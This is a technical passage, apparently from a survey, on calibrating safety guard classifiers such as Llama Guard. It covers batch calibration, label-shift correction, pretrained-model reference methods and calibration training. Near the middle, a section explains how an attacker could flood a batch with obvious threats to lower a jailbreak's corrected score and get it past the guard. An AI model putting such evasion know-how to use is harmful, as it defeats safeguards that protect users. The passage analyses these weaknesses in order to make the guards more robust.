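Here ℓ is the original log-odds of "unsafe" and m is the average p(unsafe) over the batch. (Liu and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the average, presumably a misprint, since it would mean taking the logarithm of a negative number.) The correction needs no extra runs, because the guard scores the messages anyway, and no stored text, because m can be calculated from a running total of the scores.

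Suppose a batch has an average p(unsafe) of 0.06, and one harmless prompt in it scores 0.10. Dividing the prompt's probabilities by the batch averages gives 0.10 / 0.06 = 1.67 for "unsafe" and 0.90 / 0.94 = 0.96 for "safe", which rescale to 0.64 and 0.36. The guard now blocks this prompt and every other message that originally scored above 0.06, because the corrected guard labels a message "unsafe" whenever its original score exceeds the batch average.

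*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) averages the log-probabilities instead of the probabilities, which can make a large difference for a guard with extreme scores. If nine messages score 0.01 and one scores 0.99, the average probability is 0.108, and the guard blocks messages that score above that. Averaging the log-probabilities lowers the cut-off to 0.025.

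Zhou and colleagues tested their method on Google's PaLM 2 across 13 tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and measured accuracy rather than calibration. With one example per label in the prompt, the method raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small version and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. Without examples, the usual setting for guards, the small version's average rose only from 63.0% to 64.1%. Its accuracy fell by 2 to 18 points on four of the tasks, and in all four some answers are more common than others.

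### The hidden assumption of equal classes

A perfectly calibrated guard's average p(unsafe) equals the base rate. If the guard in the example is calibrated, 6% of the batch is unsafe, and one in ten of the prompts that score 0.10 is unsafe. Batch calibration treats the whole gap between the average of 0.06 and 0.5 as bias and removes it, which raises a score of 0.10 to 0.64. The new score would be right only if half of all prompts were unsafe.

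If half of the batch really were unsafe, the correction would help, but the scores alone can't show whether that is so.

Other methods that learn from a batch make the same assumption. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes one for sound recordings. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points on balanced batches, but by only 3.1 points when the most common class was 20 times as frequent as the rarest. It still helped on skewed batches, whereas batch calibration often made guards worse.

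### Results on guards

Liu and colleagues applied batch calibration to their nine guards, using each full test set as the batch. Average ECE over the seven prompt datasets rose for all six guards that classify prompts. The table lists their results by dataset, ordered by the share of unsafe items. Each ECE figure is a recalculated average, over the six guards for prompt datasets and over all nine for response datasets.

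| Dataset | Unsafe | ECE before | ECE after | Guards that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 13% | 15.0 | 22.6 | 0 of 6 |
| WildGuardMix responses | 17% | 20.5 | 25.1 | 2 of 9 |
| OpenAI prompts | 31% | 19.4 | 20.5 | 2 of 6 |
| WildGuardMix prompts | 44% | 19.4 | 16.2 | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest prompts | 44% | 15.6 | 14.9 | 4 of 6 |
| HarmBench responses | 45% | 19.8 | 18.3 | 9 of 9 |
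| SafeRLHF responses | 50% | 22.0 | 20.3 | 7 of 9 |
| BeaverTails responses | 55% | 22.8 | 22.0 | 7 of 9 |
| Aegis prompts | 65% | 24.8 | 24.6 | 3 of 6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests prompts | 100% | 16.2 | 35.1 | 0 of 6 |
| HarmBench prompts | 100% | 37.2 | 45.9 | 1 of 6 |

Average ECE fell on all six datasets where 44% to 65% of items are unsafe, and rose on the other five. This pattern supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion that unequal shares of safe and unsafe items had spoiled the correction.

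The correction raised Llama Guard 3's ECE on SimpleSafetyTests from 7.6 to 24.9. The guard had correctly labelled 99% of that dataset's prompts unsafe. If its average p(unsafe) was 0.92, for example, the correction would lower a score of 0.90 to 0.44 and turn a right answer into a wrong one. On ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe, the correction raised scores instead, and ECE rose from 14.5 to 20.5.

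On ToxicChat, the correction harmed some guards more than others. Llama Guard 1's ECE rose only from 11.0 to 12.1, while that of Aegis-Guard Permissive rose from 8.2 to 27.9, probably because the Aegis guard's scores are less extreme. With a batch average of 0.15, a score of 0.20 rises to 0.59, which changes the label, but a score of 0.01 rises only to 0.05. The correction may therefore do the most harm to guards with less extreme scores.

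Even on the balanced datasets, the average improvement was small, between 0.2 and 3.2 points. Like contextual calibration, the method can't make a guard less confident in both labels.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a version with adjustable strength, where 0 leaves the scores unchanged and 1 applies the full correction. Choosing the strength with 128 labelled examples per class raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. For an operator with mostly harmless traffic, the best strength might be zero or even negative. But choosing the strength requires labels, and an operator who has them could use Platt scaling instead.

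### How large should the batch be?

About ten unlabelled inputs were enough in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but ten are too few when unsafe messages are rare, because whether the guard blocks a message then depends on what else is in the batch. Suppose safe messages score 0.01 and unsafe ones 0.99. A batch of ten usually contains no unsafe message, so its average is 0.01, and calibrating with that average raises a borderline score of 0.05 to 0.84. If the batch happens to contain one unsafe message, the average is 0.108 and the same score rises only to 0.30.

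The method can also average over all batches so far, which makes m more stable as traffic accumulates. But m then reacts slowly to new traffic, because the 100th batch has a weight of only 1%. Liu and colleagues note that choosing the batch size may itself require labelled validation data.

### Correcting for a known base rate

Suppose an operator has calibrated a guard on labelled examples, half of them unsafe, but only 1% of live messages are unsafe. If safe and unsafe messages each look the same as before, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, state it for any number of labels. With two labels it is

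new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.90 has odds of 0.90 / 0.10, or 9. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.01 / 0.99, or 0.0101. The new odds are therefore 9 × 0.0101, or 0.091, and the new probability is 0.08.

Counting messages gives the same answer. Suppose 9% of unsafe messages and 1% of safe ones score about 0.90. In the balanced examples, nine out of ten messages with that score are unsafe. Among 10,000 live messages, 100 are unsafe and 9,900 are safe, so about 9 unsafe and 99 safe messages have that score, which means about one in twelve of them is unsafe.

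This correction subtracts 4.6 from every score on the log-odds scale. Batch calibration instead raises every score whenever the average score is below one half. With an average of 0.06, it would add 2.8.

The correction doesn't change how messages rank by score, so an operator can adjust the threshold instead of the scores. To block messages with at least a 10% chance of being unsafe, the operator would block those with original scores above 0.92.

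Correcting a guard's scores for a new base rate can turn small calibration errors into large ones. If a guard gives a message 0.999 but the right figure on balanced data is 0.99, the error is less than one percentage point. After correction to a base rate of 1%, the score is 0.91 and the right figure is 0.50. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a general upper bound on the corrected error, with one term for errors in the estimated base rates and another for the original calibration error multiplied by a factor that grows with the shift. For a change from 50% to 1%, that factor is 198, so the bound guarantees almost nothing unless the guard was originally extremely well calibrated. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) also warns that correcting only for the change in class shares is not enough, because the probabilities are miscalibrated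 even without that change.

### Estimating the base rate from traffic

An operator rarely knows the base rate of live traffic. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares the two main ways to estimate it. Both combine unlabelled traffic with labelled examples from an earlier dataset, called source data.

The simpler method uses the guard's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to safe and unsafe inputs. With two labels, inverting the matrix comes down to one formula:

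base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose that on the source data a guard detects 80% of unsafe messages and flags 5% of safe ones. If it flags 6.5% of live traffic, the estimated share of unsafe messages in that traffic is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. The method works even if the guard's probabilities are poorly calibrated, because it uses only the guard's safe or unsafe decisions. It fails if the guard flags safe and unsafe messages equally often, because the formula then divides by zero.

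The estimate is unreliable when unsafe messages are rare. If the operator measured the 5% false-alarm rate on 1,000 safe examples, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.6% and 6.4%. The base rate could then be between 0.1% and 3.8%.

The other method, expectation-maximisation, uses the scores themselves. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, set out its steps:

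1. Start with the base rate of the source data.
2. Correct every live score for the current estimate of the base rate, using Bayes' rule.
3. Average the corrected scores and take the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a guard gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.9, and is calibrated on balanced data. In live traffic, 18% of messages score 0.9. The estimated share of unsafe messages starts at 50%, falls to 24%, 16%, 13% and 12% over the first four iterations, and settles at 10%. The confusion matrix gives the same answer. This guard flags 90% of unsafe messages and 10% of safe ones, so it would flag 18% of traffic if 10% of messages were unsafe.

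However, expectation-maximisation needs calibrated scores. If the same guard were overconfident and reported 0.01 and 0.99 instead, the estimate would settle at 17%. Garg and colleagues show that for a classifier of this kind, the error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas call this "somewhat circular" because the method is meant to adjust calibration, but its theory requires a classifier that is already calibrated.

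Zhang and colleagues compared expectation-maximisation with the confusion-matrix method on photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, with large changes in how common each kind was and 2,500 labelled source examples. Without calibration, expectation-maximisation had 2.7 times the error of the confusion-matrix method. After temperature scaling with an added offset for each class, its error was about a third lower than the confusion-matrix method's. With two classes, that calibration is the same as Platt scaling. This is a reason to fit Platt scaling on the source data before using expectation-maximisation.

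A better estimate of the base rate doesn't always lead to better decisions. In the same study, correcting the scores for extreme shifts slightly raised accuracy but lowered average recall, because the classifier missed more examples of the rare classes. A guard that rarely sees unsafe messages would therefore miss more of them. The operator can avoid this by lowering the threshold according to how much harm a missed message could do.

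### A rough test with guard data

None of these studies tested guard models, but Liu and colleagues published enough error rates for a rough check of the confusion-matrix method. On WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 flagged 65.1% of unsafe prompts and 4.4% of safe ones. The table gives base-rate estimates for other datasets, calculated from those two rates with WildGuardMix as the source data and the other datasets' labels treated as unknown.

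| Dataset | Flagged | Estimated unsafe | Actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 43% | 31% |
| XSTest | 38% | 55% | 44% |
| Aegis | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99% | 156% | 100% |

Leaving aside SimpleSafetyTests, where the estimate is impossible, the estimate is closer to the truth than the plain share of flagged prompts only for Aegis. The formula assumes that the guard detects the same share of unsafe prompts on every dataset, but Llama Guard 3 missed 18% of them on XSTest and 50% on ToxicChat. These datasets also define "unsafe" differently, so the test is harsher than comparing an operator's own past and present traffic would be.

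### Labelling a little traffic instead

An operator who is allowed to read some live messages can estimate the base rate directly. If 20 out of 1,000 randomly chosen messages are unsafe, the base rate is plausibly between 1.1% and 2.9%. This range is narrower than the one the confusion matrix gave with 1,000 labelled safe examples, and it doesn't depend on messages looking the same as before.

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, calibrate the classifier on plentiful source labels, then use a few labels from the new traffic only to adjust for the changed class shares. In their analysis, ignoring constant factors, this takes about 100 new labels to reach an average squared error of 0.01, compared with 1,000 for calibrating from scratch on the new data. The reduction still depends on label shift, because the source calibration has to remain valid for each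 class.

### Estimating calibration error without new labels

Source data can also help an operator check calibration on unlabelled traffic. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) estimate how many unsafe messages each bin of scores should contain, then compare that estimate with the total number of messages in the bin.

Suppose the source data has 500 unsafe examples, and 45 of them (9%) score about 0.90. The operator estimates that 2% of 10,000 live messages, or 200, are unsafe. If unsafe messages still look the same as in the source data, 9% of those 200, or 18, should score about 0.90. The operator counts 120 live messages with that score, so about 15% of them should be unsafe. The gap between score and frequency in this bin is 75 percentage points. To estimate the calibration error, the operator averages the gaps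 across all bins, weighting each by its share of live messages.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested this with four language models that predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They changed the mix of reviews so that all five ratings were equally common. The table shows 100 times their measure of calibration error, which squares the gaps.

| Model | Before the shift | After the shift | Estimate without new labels |
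|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 1.71 | 3.50 | 3.36 |
| DistilBERT | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |

Using the old error to predict the new one would have understated it by about half or more, while the estimate was always within 0.25 of the true value. The estimate was less accurate with small samples. On images of possible tumours, it was least accurate with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the smallest sizes tested.

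These tests show how well the method works when its assumption holds. The researchers created the shift by removing reviews at random within each rating, so reviews with a given rating looked the same before and after. They acknowledge that real data usually doesn't behave this way.

### New attacks break the assumption

Label shift is a reasonable model of an epidemic, where more people have a disease but its symptoms stay the same. It is a worse model of attacks on AI systems, because attackers rewrite unsafe requests until the guard no longer recognizes them. Unsafe messages then stop looking like those in the source data.

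The guard that detects 80% of unsafe messages and flags 5% of safe ones might run on traffic that is 2% unsafe. If a new jailbreak then spreads and makes up another 4% of messages, and the guard detects only 10% of these, the base rate triples to 6%. But the guard flags 6.7% of traffic instead of 6.5%, and the confusion-matrix estimate rises only from 2.0% to 2.3%. An operator who corrected the scores with this estimate would make them too low during an attack.

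Safe messages can change too. If the operator opens the service to medical students and their questions about drugs raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%, the estimated base rate rises to 5.9% even though the true rate is still 2%.

An operator can sometimes tell from unlabelled traffic that the label-shift assumption has failed. Under label shift, the distribution of live scores must be a mixture of the source distributions for safe and unsafe inputs, as Garg and colleagues' equations imply. If no mixture reproduces the live scores, or the estimated base rate is above 100% or below zero, the score distribution of at least one class has changed. But the operator can't detect a jailbreak this way if it scores exactly like ordinary safe messages.

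### Attackers can change the batch

Batch calibration corrects each message's score using the other messages in the batch, so an attacker can lower a jailbreak's corrected score without rewording the jailbreak. Suppose 1,000 ordinary messages have an average p(unsafe) of 0.06. A jailbreak that scores 0.40 before correction gets a corrected score of 0.91, and the guard blocks it. The attacker then sends 1,000 crude threats that each score 0.99. The guard blocks these too, but they raise the average to 0.525, which lowers the jailbreak's corrected score to 0.38, and the guard lets it through.

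The same flood has the opposite effect on a base-rate correction. If 2% of the ordinary messages are unsafe, the correction lowers a score of 0.90 from a guard calibrated on balanced data to 0.16. With the threats included, 51% of all messages are unsafe and the score stays at 0.90. The guard would then block many harmless messages from ordinary users.

A larger batch doesn't necessarily protect against this. *TTN* (2023) studied image classifiers that adjust to each batch. It found that larger batches gave higher error rates than small ones when the test images were sorted by class, so that most batches contained only one class. Traffic during a coordinated attack may be similarly uneven.

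Calculating a separate average for each account would stop one user's messages from affecting another user's scores, and *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* includes a version of batch calibration with separate averages for subgroups. For a guard, however, this would favour the worst accounts. If every message from an account scores 0.90, the account's average is also 0.90, and the correction reduces each score to 0.50. Calculating the average over a period without known attacks and keeping it fixed would be safer, but the correction would still assume that half of the traffic is unsafe.

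## Can another model stand in for the missing labels?

Batch calibration and the corrections for label shift use only the guard's own scores on live traffic. Running a second model on the same messages adds information. Most language models are first pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text, then fine-tuned to follow instructions or, for a guard, to label messages. The pretrained version is often better calibrated than the fine-tuned one. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the pretrained model's probabilities in place of labels to fit a temperature.

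### Matching the pretrained model

Their method is called disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). The operator runs both models on unlabelled inputs and keeps the inputs on which both choose the same label. The operator then finds the temperature that brings the fine-tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's. For a guard with two labels, this means choosing T to minimize

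Σ a_i × [p_i × ln(p_i / q_i) + (1 − p_i) × ln((1 − p_i) / (1 − q_i))]

Here p_i is the pretrained model's p(unsafe) for input i, and q_i is the guard's p(unsafe) after dividing its log-odds by T. The factor a_i is 1 if the two models agree on the label and 0 if they don't. The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

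Suppose the guard gives a message log-odds of 4, or a p(unsafe) of 0.98, and the pretrained model gives it a p(unsafe) of 0.88. Dividing the guard's log-odds by a temperature of T = 2 gives log-odds of 2, which correspond to 0.88, so the two models now match. This doesn't require knowing whether the message is unsafe, because the pretrained model's probability replaces the accuracy that ordinary temperature scaling would measure.

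### Why disagreements push the temperature too high

When Luo and colleagues fitted the temperature on all inputs, the corrected models became underconfident. Suppose the guard again gives log-odds of 4, but the pretrained model gives a p(unsafe) of 0.30 and so predicts "safe". The guard's p(unsafe) is 0.88 at T = 2, 0.73 at T = 4 and 0.51 at T = 100. Raising the temperature brings it closer to 0.30 but can never take it below 0.5, so the best temperature for this input is infinite.

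With two labels, every disagreement has this effect, because a pretrained model that chooses the other label must give the guard's label less than one half. With more labels, some disagreements don't. If a fine-tuned model gives four answer options logits of 10, 9, 0 and 0, and the pretrained model gives the first option 20% and the second 80%, the best temperature is about 3. (Luo and colleagues state a broader rule, that the temperature is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the chosen label less than an equal share. This example breaks that rule, but it does hold for two labels.)

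Dropping the messages on which the two models disagree can change the result considerably. Suppose a guard gives 100 messages log-odds of 4 or −4. The pretrained model agrees on 90 of them, with a confidence of 0.88, and gives the guard's label a probability of 0.30 on the other 10. Fitting the temperature on all 100 messages gives T = 2.6 and lowers the guard's confidence to 0.82, while fitting on just the 90 agreements gives T = 2.0 and a confidence of 0.88.

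The correct confidence depends on how often the guard is right when the models disagree. Suppose it is right on about 88% of the agreements. If it is also right on 9 of the 10 disagreements, its overall accuracy is 88% and DACA gives the correct confidence. If it is right on only 3 of the 10, its overall accuracy is 82% and DACA leaves it overconfident. Luo and colleagues expect something closer to the first case, because fine-tuning usually makes a model more accurate.

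### Results on question answering

The main test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with a separate temperature for each subject. DACA cut the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 to 8.6 points, while temperature scaling with labels cut it to 9.75. The labelled method probably did worse because it had only a small validation set for each subject. It beat DACA on some other models, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it reached 8.3 points and DACA reached 9.5.

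On MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, DACA and labelled temperature scaling gave almost the same ECE (3.9 and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct). Labels had their largest advantage on maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where DACA lowered ECE from 15.2 to 7.5 and labelled temperature scaling lowered it to 3.0.

DACA can use a different pretrained model from the one that the developer fine-tuned. Luo and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2 to 7.0 using the pretrained Gemma-3-12B as the reference. An operator could therefore try DACA on a hosted guard that returns probabilities, even if the guard's pretrained version is not public.

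Luo and colleagues also ran one test with two labels, as guards usually have. Each model answered a question and then judged, "Yes" or "No", whether its answer was correct. ECE fell for all six models, from 31.0 to 5.2 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but only from 47.2 to 25.4 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Even the low figures are weak evidence, because after correction all six models had a Brier score above 0.25 and a negative log-likelihood above 0.69. A constant probability of one half would have done better on both.

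### Giving disagreements some weight

DACA can discard much of the data. In *SupportCal*, a different team, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), found a median disagreement rate of 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of maths problems. When they gradually put the disagreements back at full weight, ECE fell until roughly 40% to 60% of them were included, then rose.

The method keeps every example on which the pretrained and fine-tuned models disagree, but gives it a weight between 0 and 1. Examples on which they agree have a weight of 1. The weight for a disagreement is the product of two numbers. The first is the pretrained model's probability for the fine-tuned model's label, divided by its probability for its own most probable label. The second is the average of the same ratio over one to four other pretrained models of similar size.

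In the example with 100 messages, the first number is 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. If the other models' ratios average 0.60, each disagreement gets a weight of 0.26. The fitted temperature is then 2.2 and the confidence is 0.86. Both values fall between those from dropping the disagreements and those from counting them fully.

The table shows average ECE in percentage points, with two extra pretrained models for MedMCQA and the tweets and one for MathQA.

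| Task | Models tested | No correction | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 31.9 | 6.65 | 5.07 |
| MathQA | 7 | 26.4 | 7.79 | 5.70 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 6 | – | 16.59 | 15.06 |

A few models account for much of the improvement. On MedMCQA, Gemma3-4B's ECE fell from 9.2 to 2.9, while six of the twelve models improved by less than a point. On MathQA, more than half of the total gain came from Yi-1.5-9B, which fell from 19.8 to 11.3. The extra models seem to matter, since using only the first number as the weight raised Qwen2.5-14B's ECE on MathQA to 8.4, compared with 6.1 for both DACA and the full method.

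Sorting tweets into three sentiments is closer to moderation than answering exam questions is, and both methods left an average ECE of at least 15 on that task. *SupportCal* doesn't compare its results with temperature scaling on labelled examples, so the remaining error may come from either the pretrained reference or the limits of a single temperature.

The gains may also be smaller with two labels. On exam questions, some disagreements favour a finite temperature, and the weighting gives these more influence on average. For a guard, every disagreement raises the temperature, so SupportCal always gives a higher temperature than DACA. It can therefore help only if DACA's temperature is too low.

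### Is the pretrained model calibrated?

Both methods copy the pretrained model's confidence, including any error in it. If that model is 20 points overconfident on a certain kind of message, the corrected guard will be overconfident too. An operator without labels cannot check for this error on their own traffic.

Evidence from open-ended questions is mixed. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fine-tuned model's answer to its pretrained version and uses the average probability that version assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an ECE of 3.1 on a set of trivia questions but 18.7 to 29.6 on three other sets, where temperature scaling with labelled data reached 4.6 to 9.3. The pretrained model's confidence was still better calibrated than the fine-tuned model's own, which had an ECE of at least 38 on those three sets. However, these results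 use the pretrained model's confidence in another model's answers, which may be less reliable than its confidence in its own.

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) found that pretrained models' confidence was poorly calibrated in their tests of models that write out their reasoning. Their method uses a model's agreement with itself in place of labels. The model answers each unlabelled question twice, and the method uses isotonic regression to estimate how often the two answers match at each level of confidence. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, this cut average ECE from 19.7 to 6.9, compared with 5.1 for a similar method trained on labels.

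Self-agreement would add nothing for a guard that outputs its label as a single token, because repeated sampling only reproduces the probability the guard already gives. If its p(unsafe) is 0.98, about 98% of the samples will be "unsafe". Self-agreement could help with guards that reason before giving a verdict, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. But if a guard mislabels a jailbreak the same way every time, self-agreement would give the wrong label high confidence.

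### Predicting the temperature from other tasks

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses labels from other tasks to train a small network that takes the language model's internal representation of an input and outputs a temperature. Training adjusts the network so that its average temperature over a batch from one task gives the correct labels high probability. For a new task, the operator runs the network on unlabelled inputs and averages the temperatures. This requires access to the language model's internal representations as well as its scores.

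Shen and colleagues trained the Thermometer network on 56 MMLU subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every subject. For Llama 2 Chat 7B, ECE fell on all 57 subjects, and the average fell from 26.0 to 7.8. One temperature fitted on the other subjects' pooled labels gave an average of 11.9, and temperatures fitted on each subject's own labels gave 6.2. Thermometer did better than ordinary temperature scaling when the new subject had fewer than about 30 labels.

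Results on less similar tasks were weaker. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Thermometer with the same model did no better than the pooled temperature, within the margin of error. Its average ECE on MMLU fell sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that.

A guard developer could use public safety datasets as Thermometer's training tasks. Liu and colleagues reused a temperature from XSTest alone, whereas Thermometer could learn how the best temperature varies across a dozen datasets. However, some of that variation comes from different definitions of "unsafe", and the network cannot infer those definitions from unlabelled messages. The next section includes Thermometer's result on a guard.

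### Training on the model's own judgements

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use a frozen copy of the same model instead of a second model. Their method, SECL, relies on the fact that a model's estimate of the probability that an answer is true is often more reliable than its stated confidence in that answer. The model first gives an answer and a confidence level. The frozen copy then estimates the probability that the answer is true, does the same for several alternative answers, and compares the estimates to get a second confidence level.

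If the stated confidence and the confidence from the judgement differ by more than one step on a ten-step scale, SECL updates a small set of LoRA weights to bring the stated confidence closer to the judgement's. Each update aims to close half of the gap, with the gap capped at 0.15. For example, if the stated confidence is 0.90 and the judgement gives 0.30, the gap of 0.60 is capped at 0.15, so the new target is 0.90 − 0.075 = 0.825. To save computation, SECL trains only in bursts of 50 questions, which start when a change in the model's output suggests that the type of question has changed.

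On a stream of 2,000 questions, SECL cut the ECE of four small models by 56% to 78%. Gemma 2-2B's ECE, for example, fell from 25.6 to 5.6. But for three of the four models, confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Phi 3.5-Mini, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.60 to 0.52. An operator who uses confidence to choose messages for review would lose more from this than they gain from the lower ECE.

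The training needs no labels, but Hedna and colleagues chose its settings by comparing ECE across experiments, and measuring ECE requires labels. The results also depend heavily on the choice of signal. When they replaced the true-or-false judgement with agreement among ten sampled answers, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose to 43.2, compared with 17.0 without any training. On Qwen 2.5-3B, the model's judgements were worse calibrated than its stated confidence, and SECL brought no improvement. An operator without labels can't tell in advance whether their model will have the same problem.

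SECL also seems a poor fit for guards. A guard already chooses between two labels, so asking whether "unsafe" is correct repeats almost the same question. SECL also changes the model's weights during use, so the operator would have to keep retesting the guard.

### Matching the uncertainty of an earlier version

Entropy matching suits a model that its developer keeps retraining. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) adapts the method from DACA. Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. With two labels it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The developer calibrates the first version with labels and records its average entropy on a set of inputs. After each retraining, they choose the temperature that gives the new version the same average entropy on those inputs.

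Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers for five rounds, using different training methods. For every method except one, entropy matching gave an ECE within 1 point of that from refitting the temperature on new labels. With ordinary training, the original temperature still worked just as well, so that result is little evidence for entropy matching. With a training loss that made the model underconfident, the ECE was 14.7 with the original temperature, 9.4 with entropy matching and 9.1 with refitting on new labels.

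The method works if retraining changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy, which stayed near 57% in that study. Suppose a guard's first version is right 88% of the time and has a confidence of 0.88 on every message. Retraining raises its accuracy to 94% and moves its log-odds to 6 or −6. Entropy matching sets T to 3.0, which brings the confidence back to 0.88, so the guard is underconfident by 6 points. Developers usually retrain a guard to make it more accurate, so this error is likely.

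### Which methods avoid labels entirely?

| Method | Labels needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | None | Unlabelled inputs and a pretrained model |
| SupportCal | None | Unlabelled inputs, the model's own pretrained version and at least one other pretrained model |
| SECL | None for training, but some to choose its settings | A stream of inputs and weights that the operator can train |
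| Thermometer | Many, from other tasks | Unlabelled inputs and the model's internal representations |
| Entropy matching | One set, for the first version | Unlabelled inputs and the first version's calibrated scores |

Only DACA and SupportCal avoid labels entirely, and even they rely on earlier labelled tests for evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated. Thermometer and entropy matching still need labelled data, but the operator does not have to label again for a new task or version.

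### Would a pretrained model work for a guard?

In most of these tests, the correct answer was a fact that a pretrained model could have learned from ordinary text. Whether a message is unsafe, however, depends partly on the operator's policy. If a company allows questions about recreational drugs, a guard trained on that policy labels them safe, but the pretrained model may label many of them unsafe. The operator can add the policy to the pretrained model's input, but a model that has only learned to continue text may not apply it reliably.

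DACA would then drop the drug questions and fit the temperature on the other messages. The drug questions are the cases that fine-tuning changed, and possibly the ones where the guard makes the most mistakes, but DACA would apply the same correction to the guard's confidence on them as on everything else. SupportCal would include them with low weights. It would also choose its extra models by how strongly they support the guard's labels, so if the guard is biased towards "safe", SupportCal may favour models with the same bias.

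Agreement can be misleading too. If both models label a jailbreak "safe", DACA treats it as an ordinary agreement, and the pretrained model's confidence in the wrong label supports the guard's. In traffic where 98% of messages are harmless, nearly all agreements will be on "safe", so the temperature will be of little use in judging how far to trust an "unsafe" label.

A single temperature can't correct a lean towards one label. Luo and colleagues also used the pretrained model to fit matrix scaling, which adds an offset. On MedMCQA, this worked about as well as fitting matrix scaling with labels. But for a guard, the offset would copy any lean in the pretrained model, and GPT-3's response to "N/A" showed how strong such a lean can be.

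DACA has two advantages over batch calibration. It does not assume that half of the traffic is unsafe. It also sets only a temperature, so a poor reference model would distort deferral and decisions at other thresholds but would not add false alarms or misses at the usual threshold of 0.5.

### A test on guards

Neither Luo and colleagues nor *SupportCal* tested a guard, but the experiment would take few resources. For Llama Guard 3 on the WildGuardMix prompts, Liu and colleagues reported an ECE of 20.5 without correction and 16.4 with 100 labels. A researcher could hide the labels of the training prompts, run both Llama Guard 3 and its pretrained version on those prompts with the same instruction and list of categories, fit a temperature with DACA, and measure ECE on the test prompts. An ECE near 16 would mean that the pretrained model can replace about 100 labels, and one near 20 would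 mean that it barely improves calibration.

The researcher should also measure the pretrained model's own ECE, and report the guard's calibration separately for agreements and disagreements, and for "safe" and "unsafe" labels. An average could improve because DACA helped on the agreements, even if the guard remained badly overconfident on the disagreements. An operator could not then rely on the guard where the policy matters most.

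WildGuardMix also doesn't follow Llama Guard's policy exactly, so a second test should use messages labelled by the operator's policy team, including some where the policy differs from common opinion. Repeating this second test after a policy change, with the new rules in both models' instructions, would show whether the pretrained model responds to the policy or only to how harmful a message sounds.

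## What does training for calibration achieve that a post-hoc correction does not?

Training-time calibration changes how a guard learns, usually through the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. When an operator has labelled examples that match the traffic, this seems to improve calibration little more than fitting a temperature after training does. It may help more on kinds of input the operator has no labels for, such as records of what an AI agent did, but the main evidence for that comes from one guard, UniGuard.

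### Label smoothing and focal loss

With hard labels, a guard can always lower its loss by raising its confidence in a correct label. Label smoothing removes this incentive by making the target less extreme. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, define the new target as

y′ = (1 − α) × y + α / K

where y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, K is the number of labels, and α sets the strength. For an unsafe example with two labels and α = 0.1, the target is 0.95 for "unsafe" and 0.05 for "safe". The loss is then lowest, at 0.20, when p(unsafe) is 0.95. It rises to 0.35 if p(unsafe) reaches 0.999.

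Focal loss keeps the hard labels but shrinks the penalty on examples that the guard already gets right:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

Here p is the probability of the correct label, and the developer chooses γ. With γ = 2, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers this loss by only 0.001, but lowers the ordinary loss by 0.095.

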